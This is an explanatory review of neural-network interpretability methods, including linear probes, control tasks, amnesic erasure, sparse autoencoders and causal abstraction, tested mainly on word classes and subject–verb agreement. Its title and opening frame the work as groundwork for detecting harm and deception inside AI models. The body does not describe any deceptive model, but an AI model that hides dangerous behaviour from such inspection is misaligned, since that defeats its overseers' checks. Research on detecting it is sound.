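# What decades of searching neural networks for syntax suggest about finding harm, deception and consent inside AI models

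## How researchers look for a category inside a network

Linguists sort words into nouns and verbs. Moral philosophers sort actions into harmful and harmless ones, and agreements into those made with consent and those made without it. Scholars drew up these categories long before anyone built a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers have looked for such categories inside neural networks since about 1990, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman examined small networks that had learned from simple sentences. The field that grew out of this work, interpretability, studies what happens between a network's input and its output. Whether the category is nouns or lies, researchers ask if the network has it too and how they would know.

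Much of the current interest comes from AI safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that looking inside models will expose dangerous behaviour that tests of their output miss. Researchers have looked for syntax for longer, though, and most of the methods they now use to look for harm or deception were first seriously tested, and first fell short, on parts of speech.

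### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to each list, so the numbers for "love" in "love is blind" come to reflect the words around it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and an activation's position along the line can represent a property, such as how noun-like a word is.

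According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence supports the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions in a network, but known counterexamples count against the strong claim that all concepts do.

The standard tool for finding a direction is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations while leaving the network itself untouched. The simplest is a linear probe:

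p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability that the word is a noun.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the activation for "dog" is (1.5, 0.5), then w · h = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 2.0, so p = 0.88, and the probe classifies "dog" as probably a noun. If "ran" has the activation (0.2, 1.4), the sum is 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −1.5 and p = 0.18. The probe has found the direction of w. Moving a point in that direction changes p, but moving it at right angles to w, along (1, 2), does not.

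Such probes do very well on real networks, but their high accuracy is much weaker evidence than it looks that a network represents word classes. A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, picks the right one of 45 word classes 97.2% of the time. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran the same kind of probe on an untrained network stacked on ELMo's context-free word vectors. That network had learned nothing about how words combine, and the probe still reached 96.3%. Most words usually belong to one class, so a probe that can recognise the word can predict its class, whether or not the network has anything resembling "noun" in it.

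### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang addressed this by measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They randomly assigned each word type in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels, roughly in proportion to how common each label is, and used that label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They called this a control task, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

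| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real word classes (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes with hidden layers are themselves small neural networks. The two with 1,000 units per layer score a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on real word classes and more than twenty points higher on nonsense classes, though even the linear probe memorises a good deal.

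Hewitt and Liang repeated the exercise on a harder task, finding the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. The control version randomly assigned each word type to attach to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. But the simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accepted that some information about sentence structure may be encoded in a form that a simple probe misses.

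Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Accuracy on word classes is slightly lower for ELMo's second layer than for its first, 96.6% against 97.2%, and barely higher than for the untrained network. But the linear probe's selectivity is 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Probes on the second layer plausibly rely less on recognising the word and more on information the network derived from context.

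Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it learned random word labels with 74.48% accuracy, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have ranked last among the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* traces the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that a network's activations cannot help a probe learn random labels. Activations can help if they preserve the identity of the word.

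A control is useful when it matches the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes on the activations a model computes while writing out its reasoning. The probes predict which activations will succeed when researchers transplant them. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For a value concept, the shortcut might be topic, tone or a few telltale words, and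 a control that gives each word a random label would do little to rule those out.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought the whole enterprise rested on a confusion. Let T be the property of interest, such as word class, and S the sentence. The mutual information I(T; S) is the amount by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the property. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that processing can lose information but never create it. For BERT, another language model from 2018, this gives

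I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, however. In principle, then, one could run BERT backwards and recover the sentence from the activations. Running it backwards is also processing, so

I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

Both can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so we know without running an experiment that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

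If probing should measure mutual information, there is no reason to prefer a weak probe, since a stronger one gives a closer estimate, and no difference between a probe that "reads" the syntax and one that "learns the task". Pimentel and colleagues also asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, given how much of knowing a language consists of remembering words. They used strong probes in eleven languages to compare BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations gave more information about word class in only five of the languages, and the gain never reached 9%. For the labels of grammatical dependencies, BERT did better in every language, but by 12% at most.

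The argument is sound on its assumptions, and it shows that "is the information there?" was a poor question. An encrypted copy of a sentence contains all the information in the original, yet its nouns are hard to identify. The better question is how easily one can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that future work pursue ease of extraction, but left measuring it to others. One proposal, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, scores a probe by its accuracy and complexity together. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, describes probing as an estimate of "usable information".

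How easily a property can be recovered matters because the later layers of a network can do only limited computation. If a weighted sum recovers the property, the next layer can recover it the same way, though this doesn't show that it does.

### Interventions and sparse autoencoders

Probing is correlational, a criticism that Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists alongside disputes over baselines, metrics and the choice of classifier. Researchers usually respond with an intervention, in which they change an activation in mid-computation and check whether the output changes as predicted. One kind of intervention erases a direction by subtracting from each activation its component along w. In the example above, "dog" moves from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0) and "ran" from (0.2, 1.4) to (0.6, 1.2). The probe now gives both words p = 0.38, so it no longer separates them. If the model starts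 to treat nouns as verbs, the direction mattered. Often it matters less than the probe's accuracy suggested. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes work in which researchers removed highly readable linguistic information and did not always see a major effect on the model's performance. Another kind of intervention, patching, copies part of an activation from one text into the model's processing of another. Ideally the texts form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the property under study. A null result is hard to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A positive result can also mislead if the change damaged neighbouring properties.

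Probes and most interventions start from a category that somebody has already chosen, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and almost all the numbers in z are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry, or feature, is active and give it a name. Because training uses no labels, a feature that matches "noun" or "deception" would be less suspect than a probe for the same thing. In practice the dictionaries are unstable. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature may also miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature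 for "starts with S" can be inactive on "short" because a feature specific to that word is active instead. Their survey suggests that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for a concept chosen in advance. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that many of the old criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal grounding, also apply to sparse autoencoders.

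### What an unrestricted search will find

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the argument over how powerful a probe should be also applies to interventions, which had seemed for a while to avoid it. The paper examined causal abstraction, a method in which a researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, with named intermediate steps, and then searches for a map between the activations and those steps. To test the map, the researcher replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes a step with the value from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of correct predictions. Most such studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

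Sutter and colleagues proved that without the limit, and under fairly mild conditions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The conditions include that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Two theories that disagree completely about the intermediate steps could therefore both fit the same network perfectly.

In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone; the right answer is "Juana". With a sufficiently complex map, the researchers matched their algorithm perfectly even to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

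Two results from Sutter and colleagues suggest that limiting the map's complexity and testing it on new material can largely separate what the model has learned from what the map has learned. The largest of their models began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A linear map's score followed the model's performance fairly closely, while a complex map scored near 100% throughout training, and even before it began. The complex map failed, however, when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify their preference for linear maps. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too had learned some of the task.

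### Five tests

Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding when they have found a category in a network. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for grading an explanation of a model's behaviour, including stability and causal validity. The five tests below are for grading a category instead. They are drawn from the disputes just described and were made to organise this comparison of syntax with values. The researchers whose results are sorted here did not design their experiments around these tests.

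1. Readable: a simple probe recovers the category from the network's activations. "Simple" normally means linear. Failure here may only mean that the category has a more complicated form.
2. Selective: the probe beats controls and surface cues. It has to do better than it does on arbitrary labels, and better than a classifier that sees only the words, their frequency or their position.
3. General: the result holds on new kinds of text. A fresh sample from the same dataset is not enough, since the shortcuts in a dataset usually run through all of it. New vocabulary, constructions, topics or languages make a fairer trial.
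4. Used: interventions on the category change the model's behaviour as the theory predicts, and leave unrelated behaviour mostly alone. Making the output worse is easy, and proves little.
5. Unified: there is one structure, and not several under one name. If "plural" is one thing in a network, a probe that learned it from nouns should also work on verbs. Steering alone cannot settle this. As Barez and colleagues note about refusal, a direction that makes a model refuse or comply need not be the only way in which the model represents refusing.

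A category that passes all five tests is cleanly locatable. A category can also pass some tests and fail others, in almost any combination. For example, it may be easy to read from the network but play no part in the output, or it may affect the output through several unrelated structures. For many categories, researchers have not run all five tests, and a test that hasn't been run is not evidence for or against a category.

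## Nouns, verbs and other word classes

The search for linguistic categories inside networks began with word classes. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) tested whether a network could learn anything about grammar from word order alone. He wrote a program that generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences from a 29-word vocabulary. The program filled in templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun" to produce sentences such as "woman eat bread", then joined all the sentences into one continuous sequence.

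Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a place reserved for that word. The list for "man" was therefore no more similar to the list for "woman" than to the list for "smash". The network had 150 hidden units, whose values make up its activation. With each word, it also received a copy of its activation from the previous word, which served as a memory. Its only task was to predict the next word, and it went through the sequence of about 27,500 words six times.

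Many words can follow "woman", so no one could predict the next word exactly. Elman therefore compared the network's output with how often each possible word came next. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

He then stopped training the network, ran the sentences through once more and averaged each word's activations over all the contexts it appeared in. This gave 29 points, one for each word. A clustering procedure joined the nearest points into groups and the nearest groups into larger ones until they formed a tree. One main branch held the verbs and another held the nouns. The verbs divided into those that require an object, those that take none and those that can do either. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Breakable things and food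 each had their own branch.

Elman's program used the categories to choose the words, so the categories were in the data. The network recovered them from their effect on word order. Elman used no labels and trained no probe, so neither could have put the categories into the tree.

Elman then gave the trained network an invented word, "zog", with a code it had never received. He replaced "man" with "zog" throughout 10,000 new sentences and allowed no further learning. In the new tree, "zog" took the place of "man". The code carried no information about the word, so this placement must have come from context. According to Elman, the network predicts "man" or a very similar word in some contexts, and its activation partly reflects that prediction.

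### Tony Plate's warning

Elman reports in a footnote that the averaging worried Tony Plate. An activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. Averaging over contexts will therefore give these words similar activations, and Plate pointed out that this could happen even in a network that had learned nothing. He advised clustering the activations for individual occurrences, to see whether each was closer to other occurrences of the same word than to occurrences of different words.

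Elman clustered the individual occurrences of words in the original vocabulary. The tree had the same shape, and every occurrence stayed within its own word's branch. That satisfies Plate's check but doesn't fully remove the worry, because an untrained network also receives the same code every time "boy" occurs, and this alone tends to group those occurrences together. A stronger control would have been to cluster the same network's activations before training, but Elman doesn't report doing so. Nor does he report clustering the individual occurrences of "zog", whose place in the tree depended entirely on context. The network's good predictions show that it had learned which words follow which, but it is less certain how much of the tree reflects that learning.

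### The pipeline claim

Researchers have since looked for word classes in much larger models, usually with probes. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found that part of speech, the usual name for word class in this literature, was among the most studied topics. They conclude that the models capture it well and note that it is easy to study because large collections of text with word-class labels already exist.

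Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made a more ambitious claim about where in a model such information sits. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, they argued that BERT's layers follow the same order as older language-processing software, which labelled the word classes, then parsed the sentence, picked out names, identified who did what to whom, and finally identified which expressions referred to the same thing.

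They located each task with two measures. For the first, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and let it learn the weights s(0), s(1) and so on, which add up to 1. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer under those weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

For the second, they trained a series of probes. The first could read only layer 0, the vectors that BERT assigns to tokens before any layer has combined them with their context. The next could read layers 0 and 1, the one after that layers 0 to 2, and so on. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

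expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at layer 1.

Suppose a probe on a three-layer network scores 89 before it can use any of the layers, then 94, 96 and 97 as each layer is added. The improvements are 5, 2 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 1.5. If the scores on another task are 60, 62, 70 and 80, its expected layer is 2.4, so it would come later in the pipeline.

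The expected layer leaves out the score at layer 0, which was already about 89% for word class. An early expected layer for word class therefore describes where BERT resolves the remaining cases, mostly words such as "run" that can belong to more than one class. It does not mean that word class is found only in the early layers.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, doubted that layer depth was the best way to explain how BERT works. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account a token's position in the sentence, the round of training and the random seed. It detected stronger regularities than those from layer to layer.

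The order itself also appears in newer models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. An October 2025 version of the paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight tasks in English and again found syntax in the early layers, meaning and names in the middle layers, and relations across a text in the late layers.

The version Li and Subramani published in 2026 focuses on two properties in six languages: a word's identity and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes recovered inflection with roughly 85% to 100% accuracy at every layer. Because only verbs have a past tense and only adjectives and adverbs have comparatives, a probe that can recover inflection can usually recover word class too. The order of the pipeline therefore doesn't establish where a category is located, since a probe's gains can come mostly from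 the early layers while the information stays readable at every layer.

### Erasing word class

None of this shows that a model uses word classes, a limit of probing that Tenney and colleagues acknowledged. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues reasoned in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that if BERT uses word class to predict words, removing word class from its activations should make it worse at predicting them.

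Removing a single direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed directions repeatedly. They trained a linear classifier with weights W to predict word class, then applied a projection P to every activation h to remove the directions the classifier used, so that W · Ph = 0. They repeated both steps on what was left until a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common class. With 12 word classes, this removed 264 directions, about a third of the dimensions in the version of BERT they used.

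Removing so many directions could damage the model regardless of what they represented, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results for activations from BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test, so its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After erasing the property (%) |
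|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Word class, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Word class, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Erasing the 12 word classes lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Elazar and colleagues then attached a code for the correct class to each erased activation and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the class label was enough to make up for the damage. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the same treatment restored accuracy to only 73.8%, so the erasure had evidently destroyed other information too.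 Removing random directions also lowered accuracy almost as much as erasing the dependency labels.

BERT normally learns by predicting words that are hidden from it, so the more telling experiment hides the word. Accuracy was 57.0% before the intervention, 54.6% after the removal of random directions and 33.3% after the erasure of the 12 classes. Most of the damage fell on function words, the small closed sets of words that hold sentences together:

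| Class of the hidden word | Correct before (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After erasing word class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" turned into "rotate", "of" into "say" and "a" into "final". A linguist would predict roughly this for a model that had lost information about word classes. Word class narrows the candidates for a missing determiner to a handful, but it leaves thousands for a missing noun, and the model has to choose among those by meaning.

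The category "noun" looks even less important by itself. When Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between nouns and everything else, the model's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to between 56.1% and 56.5%, so erasing the noun distinction itself accounts for at most about 0.7 points of the drop. Erasing the distinction for determiners lowered accuracy by almost six points.

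### Why probe accuracy did not track use

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property worsened word prediction (p = 0.871). Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information very slightly improved word prediction.

Probes detect only correlations, so some mismatch was to be expected. Timing may also contribute, since Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that the last layer still contains them without using them. When they erased information about phrase ends at different layers, with the word hidden, erasing it at layer 6 reduced BERT's performance most.

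Six properties are too few to establish that readability and use are unrelated in general. The comparison is also uneven, because erasing dependency labels removed over thirty times as many directions as erasing phrase ends, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The phrase boundary results are still enough to refute the assumption that a model must be using whatever a probe can read from its last layer.

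Word class also mattered at layers where the pipeline would not place it. When the word was visible, probes could identify its class with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasure did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, with a drop of 41 points. When the word was hidden, erasure did the most damage in and around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could identify word class accurately only towards the final layers. Tenney and colleagues used a larger version of BERT, so the layers do not correspond exactly.

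Later layers can also rebuild information about word class after it has been erased. When the word was visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy after erasure in any of the first seven layers. This is probably because the activation still identified the word, and most words have a usual class. With the word hidden, later layers had less information to work from, and after erasure at layer 2 their probes never exceeded 42% accuracy. An intervention at one layer can therefore fail to remove a category that later layers can reconstruct.

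### Word class on the five tests

Probes can read word class from a model's activations, and the evidence that they are selective, meaning that they do more than recognise words, has improved since the control tasks on ELMo. Li and Subramani found that linear probes recover a word's identity less accurately in deeper layers. In one model, DeBERTa, accuracy for word identity drops from about 90% to 30%, while accuracy for inflection stays above 90%. If probes read grammar merely by recognising words, both should fall. The comparison is imperfect because the probes must distinguish thousands of words but only a few inflections.

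Word class probably passes the test of generality too, though researchers have tested this less than the number of studies suggests. Probes for word class have worked in many languages, and Li and Subramani could read inflection in all six languages they examined, though least well in Turkish. But they trained and tested their probes on different sentences from the same collections, and their largest model had eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, BERT accounts for 30% of all results, and most studies cover only English.

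BERT uses word class, at least in English and most clearly for function words. It is still unclear whether word class is unified. The erasure removed 264 directions, which suggests that word class is more spread out than one direction per class, but the procedure may remove more than it needs to. A better experiment would train a probe on concrete nouns such as "dog" and test it on abstract ones such as "destruction", then check whether an intervention found with one kind also works on the other. Without such a result, word class passes four tests, one of them provisionally, and the fifth is undecided.

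Some of this success comes from the way linguists define the category. They class a word as a noun mainly by its distribution, meaning the positions in which it can occur. "Destruction" names an event, not the person, place or thing of the schoolbook definition, but it counts as a noun because it can follow "the" and be the subject of a verb. A network that learns to predict words is learning about those same positions. The codes in Elman's experiment had no meaning and no endings, so, as he noted, the network could learn about classes only from which words occurred together.

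A model does not always use a category defined by distribution, though. Linguists also identify phrases partly by what can replace what in a sentence, yet BERT's last layer made no measurable use of phrase boundaries when the word to be predicted was visible. Training favours categories defined by distribution, which helps to explain why probes can read them, but whether the model uses one at a given layer depends on what it still has to compute there. Word class goes most of the way towards identifying a hidden determiner but does little to identify a hidden noun, which the model has to predict from what the sentence is about.

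## Grammatical number and subject–verb agreement

In the sentence "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular because it has to match its subject, "key", in grammatical number. Linguists call this agreement. The plural noun "cabinets", right before the verb, is an attractor, a nearby word that suggests the wrong verb form. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which human speakers made more agreement errors when the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

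A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get most short sentences right, but it would wrongly predict "are" after "the key to the cabinets". To predict "is", a network has to register that "key" is singular and keep that information while it processes "to the cabinets". The theory also predicts that if a researcher changes the stored number to plural, "is" should become "are".

### Carrying number across a clause

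Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, gave a network a small version of this problem. His artificial language had a vocabulary of 23 items: nouns, verbs, "who" and a full stop. "Boy" and "boys" had unrelated codes, so the network could learn about number only from which nouns occurred with which verbs. Sentences could contain relative clauses, as in "boy who boys chase chases boy", where "boys" is an attractor, like "cabinets".

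The network had 70 hidden units. In pilot runs, similar networks failed to learn the task when Elman gave them the full range of sentences from the start, so he trained this one in four phases. The first used only simple sentences, and in the next three the share with relative clauses rose to 25%, 50% and then 75%. In each phase, the network went through 10,000 sentences five times. On new sentences, the average cosine similarity between its predictions and the true probabilities of the next word was 0.852.

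Elman used principal component analysis to look for the stored number. This method finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. He followed the activations word by word through two sentences that the network had never received, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". On the second principal component, the activations for the two sentences diverged at the first noun and stayed apart throughout "who boys chase". They converged after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer affected which words could follow.

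A linguist would expect a record of the subject's number to behave this way. But Elman picked out the component by inspecting the activations, showed it for only a few sentences and did not intervene on it, so his results don't establish that the network's predictions depended on it.

### Two units that store number

The first results on real English were less encouraging. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) studied LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells use gates to control what they store. The networks learned agreement fairly well when trained on it directly, but made far more errors when trained only to predict the next word. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words did not provide enough information to learn such dependencies.

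Later models overturned that conclusion. One LSTM, trained only to predict words in Wikipedia text, chose the right verb form for 93.9% of the sentences in a version of the 2016 test set. To find out how, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues ablated, or switched off, each of its 1,300 units in turn by fixing the unit's activation at zero (*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, 2019). Only two of these ablations consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance, which is 50%. One did so only for singular subjects and the other only for plural ones.

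| Start of the sentence | Intact network (%) | Singular unit off (%) | Plural unit off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | little change |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | little change | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | little change | 78.3 |

In sentences with no noun between subject and verb, switching off either unit usually reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

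The gates explain how such a unit can ignore an attractor. At each word, an LSTM memory cell updates its value like this:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate is what the current word would write into the cell. To clear the cell and store the subject's number at "key", a number unit needs f near 0 and i near 1. To keep that number through "to the cabinets", it needs f near 1 and i near 0, so that "cabinets" writes nothing. Lakretz and colleagues found approximately this pattern in both number units. They also found a third unit that tracked whether the verb was still to come, staying active from the subject to the verb and then dropping sharply. Its connections to the number units were exceptionally strong, and pushed their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

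The network's other units also carried number information, but they tracked the most recent noun rather than the subject. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from these units when the subject appeared, then tested it on later words in sentences whose attractor had the opposite number. Its AUROC fell to zero around the second noun, rather than to the 0.5 expected if the information had been lost. The probe was consistently wrong because the units had switched to the second noun's number. On sentences without attractors, a probe could not have distinguished these units from the ones that track the subject.

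Because the two units have limited capacity, the network should struggle when one subject–verb pair is nested inside another. In "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", it has to remember the number of "keys" until "are" and, within that span, the number of "man" until "holds". If the units are already storing the plural of "keys", they cannot also store the singular of "man", so the network should fail on "holds". Lakretz and colleagues found similar specialised units in an Italian LSTM, then confirmed the prediction when the model scored below chance on such inner verbs. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but stayed above chance. Correctly predicting a new kind of error is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than accounting only for the network's successes.

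### Agreement in transformers

A transformer has no memory cell to protect. Its attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions, can fetch the subject's number when the verb is due. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured how much single neurons contribute to this in GPT-2 and two other transformers. Let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They set one neuron to the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite number, left everything else alone, and computed

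indirect effect = y after the change / y before the change − 1.

Suppose that after "the key to the cabinets", "are" is a tenth as likely as "is", so y = 0.10. If setting one neuron to the value it has after "the keys to the cabinets" raises y to 0.15, the neuron's effect is 0.5.

In GPT-2, the effects formed two patterns. When the verb directly followed its subject, they grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated ones, much like the division in the LSTM. XLNet, a model trained on many word orders, had only the second pattern. In versions of GPT-2 with random weights, the effects stayed close to zero above the lowest layer, so the patterns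 came from training.

### Plural as a mark on the noun

Researchers can find where a network stores grammatical number without knowing exactly what it stores there. The network might mark every noun as either singular or plural, or it might mark only plural nouns and treat the rest as singular by default. Linguists call the second kind of feature privative, and they had both analyses long before anyone could test them on a network. In 1963 the linguist Joseph Greenberg made an observation that favours a singular default. He noted that when languages suspend number agreement in certain word orders, the verb comes before the noun in those orders and is always singular.

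In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the question. They worked mainly on Pythia-70m, a small six-layer transformer, and used minimal pairs such as "the man that the dog bites" and "the men that the ...". They kept the features whose values hardly overlapped between the singular and plural versions, then copied each feature's value from one version into the other. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. If they had tested only "is" and "are", they could have mistaken a feature that tracks a particular verb or tense for one that tracks number.

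Solinsky and Pakhomov found a chain of features that carries number from the subject to the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet", a "plural noun" feature is active on "keys". Attention passes the plural information forward, partly through a feature that reflects a plural main subject. At the last word before the verb, "generate a plural verb" features raise the probability of plural verbs such as "are" and "have". When they set one of the plural-noun features to its singular value, a plural-verb feature several layers later moved on average 75% of the way to its own singular value.

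For the effect on the choice of verb, they used the same kind of fraction:

strength = (preference after the change − original preference) / (preference in the other sentence − original preference)

A strength of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as replacing "keys" with "key". The table gives results for the most influential plural-noun feature in each model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer.

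| Model | Across a phrase: plural removed | Across a phrase: plural added | Across a relative clause: plural removed | Across a relative clause: plural added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural feature from a plural noun affected verb choice far more than adding it to a singular one. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a sign that plural is marked and singular is the default. The argument seems weak, because if plural is the only marked number, adding the feature should also work well, and in Llama it worked better than removal. Their stronger evidence is that, among the embedding features that influenced verb choice in the three models, all but one were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The exception was in Llama, although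 an analysis of longer sentences in Pythia found some further singular features.

A sparse autoencoder might create some of this asymmetry itself. It can use only a few features for each activation, but it adds the same constant to every reconstruction. If singular nouns are more common, the constant could represent "singular", so only "plural" would need a feature, even if the network treated the two alike.

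*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. It identifies ten neurons that process the subject's number in Pythia-1b, a larger model from the same family, and measures their activations on 447 pairs of nouns and 144 words that are not nouns. One typical neuron averaged 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on non-nouns. The other nine followed the same pattern, responding to singular nouns about as they did to words that have no number.

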